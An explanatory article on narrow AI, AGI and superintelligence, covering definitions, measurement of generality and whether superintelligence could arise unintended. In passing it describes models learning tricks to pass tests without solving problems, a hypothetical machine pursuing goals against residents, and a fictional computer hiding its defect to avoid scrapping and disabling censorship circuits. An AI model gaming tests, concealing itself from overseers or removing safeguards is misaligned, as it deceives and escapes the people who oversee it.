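# Narrow AI, General AI and Superintelligence, and Whether a Superintelligence Could Arise Unintended

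## What do narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence mean, and what would count as unintended?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking. Researchers classify AI systems by how many kinds of task they can handle and how well they handle them. Narrow AI handles one task or a small family of tasks, however well it performs them. General AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), performs at about the level of an ordinary person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), would far exceed people across virtually all domains. Narrow systems have existed for decades, researchers disagree about whether general AI has arrived, and no superintelligence exists yet.

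Several companies are trying to build general AI, and some also want to build superintelligence. An older worry is that such a machine might arise without anyone intending to build it. Whether that could happen depends partly on engineering and partly on what counts as "unintended", since the word covers several quite different events.

### Three systems

Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the reigning world champion in 1997, and Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* lists it among the field's early successes. It is the standard example of narrow AI, and could not have played draughts unless its engineers had rebuilt it. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, describe projects of this type as relying on external intelligence, meaning that the programmers applied their own intelligence to one problem.

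AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence better than any human can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same company, specifically says that AlphaFold is not a superintelligence, because a superintelligence must be superhuman across virtually all the tasks and domains that interest people. AlphaFold cannot draft a grant application or explain to a patient what a misfolded protein does. More accurate predictions would not bring it closer to superintelligence, because it would still lack these other abilities.

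Large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, are the closest existing systems to general AI (AGI). The same model can draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and discuss a poem. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent when it released its Astra model on 3 September 2026. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, disagreed, telling Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had already announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay.

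### Where the words come from

Part of that disagreement is about vocabulary. Many writers use "weak AI" and "strong AI" as synonyms for narrow and general AI, but the philosopher John Searle introduced the terms in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) to distinguish two views about computers and minds. Weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. Neither view concerns how wide a range of tasks a program can do. Searle's chief target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Supporters of strong AI held that this program understood the stories, even though it was very narrow.

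Searle's best-known argument also separates understanding from performance. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. By the same reasoning, a program could outperform every human at everything and still have no mind.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud wanted to know how war would change once machines could replace people, and his definition reflects this. It covers systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do the work in essentially any phase of industry or warfare that would otherwise require human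 intelligence. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud also expected them to pass through "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence", which fairly describes later systems, since they are far above the human level at some tasks and below it at others.

Few AI researchers seem to have noticed Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and needed a less provocative title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Voss and Jovanović credit the term to Goertzel, Legg and Voss jointly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same idea, but Goertzel rejected that term because Searle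 had given it a different meaning, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needlessly insulting label for a program that played chess as strongly as Deep Blue. Goertzel admits that "Artificial General Intelligence" is imperfect too, because no real system is totally general, and some are only more general than others.

Most writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, in his 2014 book of that name, as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This definition doesn't specify which humans, or how many. In a paper that first appeared in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, set the bar at large groups of experts. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, and in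 perhaps a tenth of the time. The date matters because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a limit on technology, the experts could in principle build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

The same paper sets a much lower bar for AGI, at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system that matched human experts in every area without surpassing them would fall between the two bars. Other definitions of AGI set a higher bar or use a different kind of criterion. *AGI*, a survey of definitions by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which requires AGI to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". METR itself reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. The survey also includes purely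 financial criteria, such as 100 billion dollars in profits. Two people may therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### Breadth, performance and agency

Debates about AGI also tend to conflate three properties of a system: the breadth of its competence, its level of performance, and its agency, meaning whether it chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Musser illustrates the difference between breadth and performance with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the earliest large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people now use "AGI" to mean a system far above the human level.

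Agency is harder to define. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg use a standard philosophical model in which an agent has beliefs that represent the world and desires that determine what it tries to bring about. On their account, we can attribute a desire to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. A thermostat therefore counts as an agent, though an extremely specialised one, because its only desire is to switch on the air conditioning at a certain reading. Dogs and cats are general agents because their desires can direct their behaviour in many different situations, but they are not superintelligent. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is better than any human at the one goal it pursues. Jebari and Lundborg are willing to call it superintelligent with regard to that goal, though it is more usually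 described as superhuman and narrow.

A system can also be broadly competent without being an agent. A language model that answers one question at a time may be able to answer questions on almost any subject without pursuing any goal. If its developers give it a goal, a web browser and permission to keep working until the job is done, it becomes much more of an agent, even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Definitions differ on whether agency is required. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and Voss and Jovanović require at least partial autonomy. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and the informal one from Genewein and colleagues include only breadth and performance, although the mathematical measure that inspired the latter is a score for agents. The choice of definition affects which dangers one considers, because a machine needs goals of some kind to resist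 its operators, and a vast question-answering system might have none.

Consciousness is relevant only to Searle's strong AI. Gubrud explicitly sets it aside, as do Jebari and Lundborg, who cite work that finds minimal agency in bacteria, which have no nervous system. Whether a superintelligence is conscious doesn't determine whether its makers planned it.

### How developers make a model

The question of intention arises mainly because nobody writes a language model's abilities into it the way engineers largely did with Deep Blue.

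A model is a very long calculation that contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A large model has many billions of them. The calculation takes in text as numbers, combines these with the parameters, and produces a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless at first.

The first and largest stage of training is pre-training. The training program takes a passage from an enormous collection of text, has the model predict the next word, and scores the prediction. The usual score is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The score is about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01, so a lower score means a better prediction. The program then works out which way to change each parameter to lower the score, and changes them all slightly. It repeats this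 over trillions of words.

A model that has learned some chemistry will predict the next word of a chemistry textbook better than one that has not, so the adjustments favour parameters that encode chemistry, even though the formula contains nothing specific to chemistry or grammar. Musser similarly explains that this task differs from chess because predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world.

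Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The task may be to solve a mathematics problem with a known answer or to write a program that must pass a set of tests. Here, too, the developer specifies the score but not how the model should achieve it. The model can raise its score by learning to check its work or by learning a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem.

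Developers control the score, the data, the tasks and the size of the model, but they find out what it can do mostly by trying it. Some of its abilities are intended, since a company that trains a model on millions of programs hopes it will learn to program. But that hope is much less specific than a design, and the model may end up with more abilities than the developer hoped for, or different ones.

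### Four senses of "unintended"

Robin Hanson and others had argued that developers were unlikely to build general agency into a machine explicitly. Writers on AI risk who feared a general agent therefore had to describe how one might appear without anyone trying to build it. This puzzle led Jebari and Lundborg to the subject, and they found two scenarios in those writers' work.

In spontaneous emergence, a specialised system becomes a general agent as a by-product of its own improvement. An example would be a chess program that keeps improving until it begins to seek money and computing power in the outside world. Jebari and Lundborg trace the idea to passages in Bostrom's book and argue that spontaneous emergence cannot happen.

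In accidental emergence, the developers build a general agent from the start but wrongly believe it to be specialised. Jebari and Lundborg imagine a machine instructed to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it has few beliefs and little intelligence, so it looks like ordinary factory equipment. As its intelligence grows, it learns that a lot of ore lies under human settlements and that the residents would object to being moved. The instruction was always broad enough to lead to this conflict. Jebari and Lundborg consider the scenario unlikely because, they argue, only someone who wanted a general agent would be likely to build such a sophisticated machine.

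Both scenarios concern a single machine. In collective emergence, general or superhuman ability arises from many limited systems working together, though nobody designed the whole. For example, purchasing, coding and logistics agents from a hundred companies might pass work to one another until the network can carry out projects that none of the companies could. Genewein and colleagues include large collectives of AI agents among their four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, but such a collective can also be intended. In their usage, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances running in parallel, and a company that deliberately runs them has designed it.

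The remaining sense of "unintended" is overshoot, in which developers aim for more capable AI but get a system far more capable than they intended, or get it far sooner. A laboratory might use its current model to improve the training of the next one, expecting the new model to be somewhat better at programming, and end up with a system that outperforms people in most fields. Mild overshoot seems close to certain for developers who aim at the human level. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will be well above it on many.

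An unintended superintelligence is also different from an intended one with unintended goals. Suppose a company deliberately builds a superintelligence to cure diseases, but the machine pursues something else. Much of the work on AI safety is about this problem, which exists however the machine came about. Conversely, a superintelligence that nobody planned might do exactly what its users asked. A superintelligence can also be both unplanned and have unintended goals, as in the pig-iron story, where the developers misjudge how general the machine is and what its instruction will lead it to do.

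The best-known earlier classification, *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015), groups the ways an AI system can become dangerous by cause and by whether the problem began before or after deployment.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Someone designs an intelligent computer virus | Developers give the system goals that conflict with human values | A complete AI arrives from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A "seed" AI improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals |
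| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses a goal, so that a system for curing cancer tries to cause it | The system misinterprets a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A self-improving system becomes unstable, or individually safe systems become dangerous as a group |

Spontaneous emergence resembles the last column, where Yampolskiy also mentions groups of AIs, and accidental emergence would be a mistake before deployment. Overshoot resembles what Yampolskiy calls "intelligence overflow", in which a system is so far ahead of people that it can no longer communicate at their level. The fit is loose because the two schemes answer different questions. For example, an intelligent virus can be dangerous without being general, and the table has no place for a harmless superintelligence that nobody planned. Yampolskiy is most concerned about the first column, since an AI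 made malevolent on purpose is the hardest to defend against. The classification was still in use in 2024, when *The AI risk repository*, a review and database of risks from AI, took it as the starting framework for sorting risks by cause.

Hanson's premise has held up less well. METR cites statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek that they intend to build AGI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs a year later. If one of these companies built a general system, it would have done what it said it would do. It could still misjudge how far or how soon the system would surpass human level, and no single company decides what its agents can do in combination with everyone else's. Spontaneous and accidental emergence are now mainly questions for people building systems they mean to keep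 specialised.

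## How is generality measured, and how general are today's systems?

Developers who want to keep a system specialised need to measure how general it has become, but there is no accepted test. Researchers have proposed a mathematical score that covers every task a computer can simulate, tests of how quickly a system learns something new, and several comparisons with people. The same model can do very well on one of these and poorly on another.

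### A score over every possible task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence informally as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turns that definition into a formula for measuring it. An environment is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. Chess and mazes also count as environments, because a suitable reward can represent any goal.

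The agent's score, written Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbol π stands for the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. E contains all the environments that a computer can simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is therefore a weight, and each extra bit of program halves it.

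The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. The weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

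| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reward in environment 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in environment 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |
| Specialist in environment 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

The generalist narrowly gets the highest score, although each specialist easily beats it in its own specialty. If the generalist's rewards were 0.55 everywhere, it would score 0.48, below the first specialist. Because the formula combines breadth and performance, you can't tell from the number alone how much of each a system has.

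Deep Blue resembles the third specialist. The rules of chess take far more than three bits to describe, so playing chess perfectly adds almost nothing to a system's score. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions and usually repeats the best action. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, achieves the highest possible score. Genewein and colleagues treat AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum that ends at AIXI.

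Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the definition into a practical test, which they admit is not straightforward.

A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter fix one "reference machine" and argue that the choice makes little difference to K, since changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translation program. But each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight, so a difference of twenty bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for any rule of behaviour a computer can follow, there is a reference machine that gives most of the weight to an environment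 where departing from the rule means zero reward for ever. On that machine the rule scores almost the maximum, even if the rule is to do nothing. Another choice of machine gives AIXI a score close to zero. In the example above, a machine that gave environment 3 a weight of 0.9 would make its specialist the most intelligent of the three agents.

Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural, but they report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They conclude that the score depends on the choice of machine. Other critics object to the preference for simplicity itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Genewein and colleagues avoid much of this criticism by using the score as an idealisation,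 and they suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit it to tasks that interest people now or might in future.

### Learning speed and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to any measure based only on performance. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, given the knowledge and experience a system already has. As Fletcher and Khan summarise his reasoning in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), developers can use large amounts of data to improve a system's performance on a task without making it better at generalising. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition, although their tournament results would not show the difference.

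Chollet's ARC-AGI tests apply this idea. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, first had about 500 members of the public play the games. People can solve all of the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

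Leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% with an adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also stresses the gap between these two scores.

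The two set-ups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already complained about the standard set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes a game where no leading model got past the first level until the company switched these features on. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage under the standard conditions, and that these conditions also allow a fair comparison between companies. It now publishes both scores. The adapted score is a better guide to what a deployed system can do, since a customer would normally use the model with its memory features on.

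Astra did very well on Chollet's own criterion. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines. However, the count starts when the game begins, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. Human players also bring a lifetime of experience, and nobody has a good way to compare that experience with Astra's training.

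Systems that use less hardware have also made progress. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The system tests guesses about each game and saves confirmed rules in files for later use. Frieder attributes the result to many design, inference and training choices rather than to any single component. Such an entry does learn during the game, but much of its success depended on people who knew the type of test in advance.

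ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals, unlike most of life. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agrees. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model impressive but expects it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks.

### Comparisons with people

Other researchers compare systems directly with humans. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a grid with separate axes for breadth and performance, two properties that the Legg-Hutter score combines.

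| Performance level | Bar | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early language program | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
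| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A system can move down the narrow column without entering the general one, so AlphaFold can be superhuman and still narrow. The grid does not specify which tasks belong in the general column or how many of them a system must master. Fletcher and Khan regard this as the grid's central unsolved problem.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining an AGI as an AI with at least the range and level of mental ability of a well-educated adult. They chose which abilities to measure using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from decades of test results. Their list has ten broad abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and long-term memory. Each contributes up to 10% of a total "AGI score". GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%,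 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

The total hides a very uneven profile. GPT-5 did well on knowledge and mathematics but scored 0% on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues had disabled external tools for that part because they consider it misleading for a system to use one ability to make up for lacking another. *A bad definition of AGI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a real AGI might fail such a test. A machine that keeps excellent notes may not need human-like memory, just as Frieder's system manages with files. So a high score might be good evidence of general ability, but a low score would be weaker evidence that a system lacks it.

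This disagreement is much the same as the one over the two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups. Removing a model's tools makes sense when studying how it resembles a human mind. But a test of whether a developer has built something more general than intended should include the tools, because they are part of the system that acts in the world.

### One general factor or several

Anyone who uses a total of this kind assumes that abilities correlate closely enough for one number to be useful. Psychologists have studied whether this is true of people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, *g*, which usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores on modern test batteries.

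AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. The median correlation between rankings is 0.73, where 1 means identical order. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

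Estimates of how much of the variation in benchmark scores a single factor explains vary widely. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) put it at about 66% for 591 models and twelve benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds about half, using the data behind a 39-benchmark index. The methods differ, but the share falls as the number of benchmarks grows, and a wider range of tests would probably lower it further.

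According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues found three related abilities rather than a single factor: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to the changing population of models and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent the full range of mental tasks.

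Including models from different years also inflates the results, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Scores on any two tests will therefore correlate if the sample runs from 2019 to 2025, just as height and vocabulary correlate among children aged two to twelve, though neither causes the other. Krakauer tried to allow for this by analysing separate periods. The general factor's share peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after companies began to train models specifically for reasoning. The last period contains only four models, so the fall is suggestive at best.

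Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

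The difference matters a great deal for whether general AI could arise unintended. In a deep world, developers who set out to improve one skill could also improve many others, including some they never considered. Developers are unlikely to produce general AI by mistake in a contingent world, because each increase in generality costs money. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent view in the second-largest pattern in its data, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models of that period were good at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding. Heavy spending on specialised training data also supports the contingent view, but companies might buy such data even if it improved other skills too, so the question is open.

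A general factor among models also doesn't mean that models resemble people. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent both patterns, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places models and groups of people on four. By August 2026, the best models were ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These estimates are rough because only 6% of the possible scores existed. Four of the ten runs of the statistical model put the best systems below the average person on puzzles. Astra came out a few days later and may have changed these comparisons.

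Even a well-chosen scale has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores four. Likewise, a rise from 27% to 57% on the Hendrycks scale doesn't mean a system has become twice as general.

### Has AGI arrived?

Several prominent people think AGI already exists. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said much the same, but as a personal opinion. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither offered a definition or a test.

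The society, which supports research on general AI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years, from Alan Turing's imitation game to a list by Marcus and Miles Brundage of ten very different tasks, of which an AGI should manage at least eight. Astra had excellent results in some areas, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. It did much worse on AutomationBench (41.4%) and Agents' Last Exam (59.3%), and nobody had tried it directly on some of the other proposed tests. The society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra formalised and checked it.

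Before Astra existed, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in a February 2026 article in *Nature* that the language models of the time already qualified as human-level AI. They argued, among other things, that it is unreasonable to require a machine to be competent at everything, since no human is. This is a persuasive reply to anyone who treats each new failure as proof that a model lacks general intelligence, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the model could do a particular person's job.

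In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and judged the results by the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on first attempts and miss the most important findings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. A general factor can thus leave out much of what makes one system more useful than another.

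These results are compatible with the *Nature* article, because Epoch AI's employees are skilled researchers and the median adult could not do their jobs either. There is a strong case that today's best models meet the median-person bar that Genewein and colleagues set for AGI. They fall short of METR's bar, which is expert performance on nearly all non-physical work. No accepted evidence shows that any of them meets the bar for superintelligence.

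### Objections to the concept

Some critics think all these efforts rest on a confusion. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that general intelligence does not exist, since even human intelligence is highly specialised. In a public exchange in December 2025, he illustrated this with the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting the possible signals into "yes" and "no". A brain with 10^14 connections, each storing 32 bits, could represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of them, a vanishingly small fraction. LeCun thinks people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot imagine the problems that are beyond them.

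Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that although no finite system can do everything, brains can still learn a huge variety of things. Hassabis has the stronger argument about what "general" means. Almost all of LeCun's sortings have no pattern, so the Legg-Hutter score would give them practically no weight. But LeCun's argument shows that "general" always means general over some range of tasks, and that the human range is not the only one possible. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some learning programs, because so much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses.

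Emily Bender and Alex Hanna object on different grounds in *The AI Con* (2025). They regard AGI as a vague term that helps companies sell products, and connect the idea of a single general intelligence with the history of IQ testing and eugenics. Fletcher and Khan similarly call the companies' definitions political instruments, because the definitions direct attention to the abilities that suit each company's business. These criticisms are a good reason to distrust announcements like Huang's. They are weaker as objections to measurement itself, because one can ask how many kinds of task a program handles without ranking people or assuming that intelligence is one thing. They apply more strongly to the Hendrycks definition, because it takes its categories from human intelligence testing.

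In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the goal of AGI creates an illusion of agreement and encourages poor science, and that researchers should pursue more specific aims. Researchers who follow this advice could still need to measure breadth. For example, a laboratory that only wants a better tool for chemists has a reason to check whether the tool has learned to do other things.

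### Two kinds or one scale?

Generality is a matter of degree, although the words "narrow" and "general" suggest two kinds of machine, and for a long time AI systems fitted that division. Legg and Hutter observe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still have been formidable if someone had changed the rules, whereas the computer Deep Blue would not. Their example contrasts two extremes. A program that plays a hundred video games falls somewhere between them, as did the early language models, which could attempt almost any written task but did most of them badly.

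It is therefore more accurate to treat narrow and general as two ends of a scale, as long as the scale measures only breadth. Getting better at one task doesn't by itself make a system more general. Breadth also grows unevenly, since a model can gain expert knowledge of chemistry and still fail at something a child finds easy.

A scale like this has no natural point at which a system stops being narrow. A developer who wants a warning has to choose a threshold in advance and test the system on tasks outside its intended job, where nobody would otherwise have much reason to test it.

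## How has fiction imagined a machine mind that nobody planned?

In most stories about an unplanned machine mind, nobody runs such a test, and the characters learn what they have made by seeing its effects. Writers have told these stories since the nineteenth century. The causes they imagine range from evolution to a factory fault to an ordinary overnight training run, and some are much closer to real engineering than others.

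### Evolution and a factory fault

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) is an early and unusually well-argued example. Butler first tried out the idea in *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the novel, a traveller reaches a country that has destroyed its advanced machinery. He translates *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to destroy it.

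The treatise starts with evolution. Anyone who had seen the early Earth, a hot ball with a cooling crust, would have wrongly thought it incapable of producing consciousness. Machines might likewise produce a new kind of mind, and they are changing far faster than animals or plants. The writer fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine, and wants to stop machines while people still can.

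Evolution requires reproduction, and the author argues that machines reproduce through people, much as clover reproduces with the help of bees. On this theory, a machine mind needs no designer, as long as inventors keep improving machines and customers keep choosing the better ones. A rival author in the novel answers that machines are only extra limbs for people, but the Erewhonians still destroy every invention of the previous 271 years.

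In *A Logic Named Joe*, Leinster (1946) has a manufacturing fault produce the machine mind instead. A "logic" is a household screen with a keyboard, connected to "tanks", which are buildings full of recorded facts and broadcasts. People use logics for telephone calls, news, homework and business. One logic, Joe, leaves the factory with a difference too small for precision gauges to measure, and passes the regular tests. The narrator, a repairman, suspects that Joe may have hidden the difference to avoid being scrapped. Once a family has plugged it in, Joe rearranges the relays in the tank and disables the censorship circuits, so that every logic offers to tell people how to do whatever they want. A drunk learns how to sober up in minutes, a boy of fourteen gets plans for a counterfeiting machine, and there are 54 more robberies than usual in a day.

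Joe has nothing against people and only wants to "work right". The technicians can't turn off the tank because offices, broadcasters and airlines all depend on it. "Logics are civilization!" one of them protests. The repairman finally asks a public logic where to find the unusual machine, gets a truthful answer, and unplugs Joe.

The fault is hard to believe, because random damage nearly always makes a complicated machine worse, but its consequences are much more convincing. Leinster understood that a machine could do great harm just by being helpful to everyone, and that people might come to depend on it too much to switch it off.

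### Networks that wake up

In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein", which sources date to either 1964 or 1965, a telephone network becomes a mind because of its size. Engineers have just used satellites to join the world's telephone exchanges into a single network. Soon afterwards, every telephone rings at once. A group of telephone engineers work out that the combined exchanges have more switches than a brain has neurons, and that the ringing was the cry of a newborn mind. Attempts to shut down the satellites come too late.

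Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) has a similar mechanism. The authorities in a lunar colony keep adding hardware to their main computer so it can take on more jobs, until it has about one and a half times as many artificial neurons as a human brain has real ones, and it wakes up. Only Manuel, a repairman, realises this, partly because the computer has started playing practical jokes. The computer, which Manuel calls Mike, helps the colonists win their independence but falls silent after an attack on the Moon, and Manuel never learns why.

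In Robert J. Sawyer's *Wake* (2009), a mind begins to form from stray packets of data that should have expired but keep circulating on the internet. Together, the packets behave like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. When the Chinese government temporarily cuts most of China off from the rest of the network, the mind gets its first idea of something other than itself. It later learns to read with the help of a blind teenager whose implant lets her see the structure of the web.

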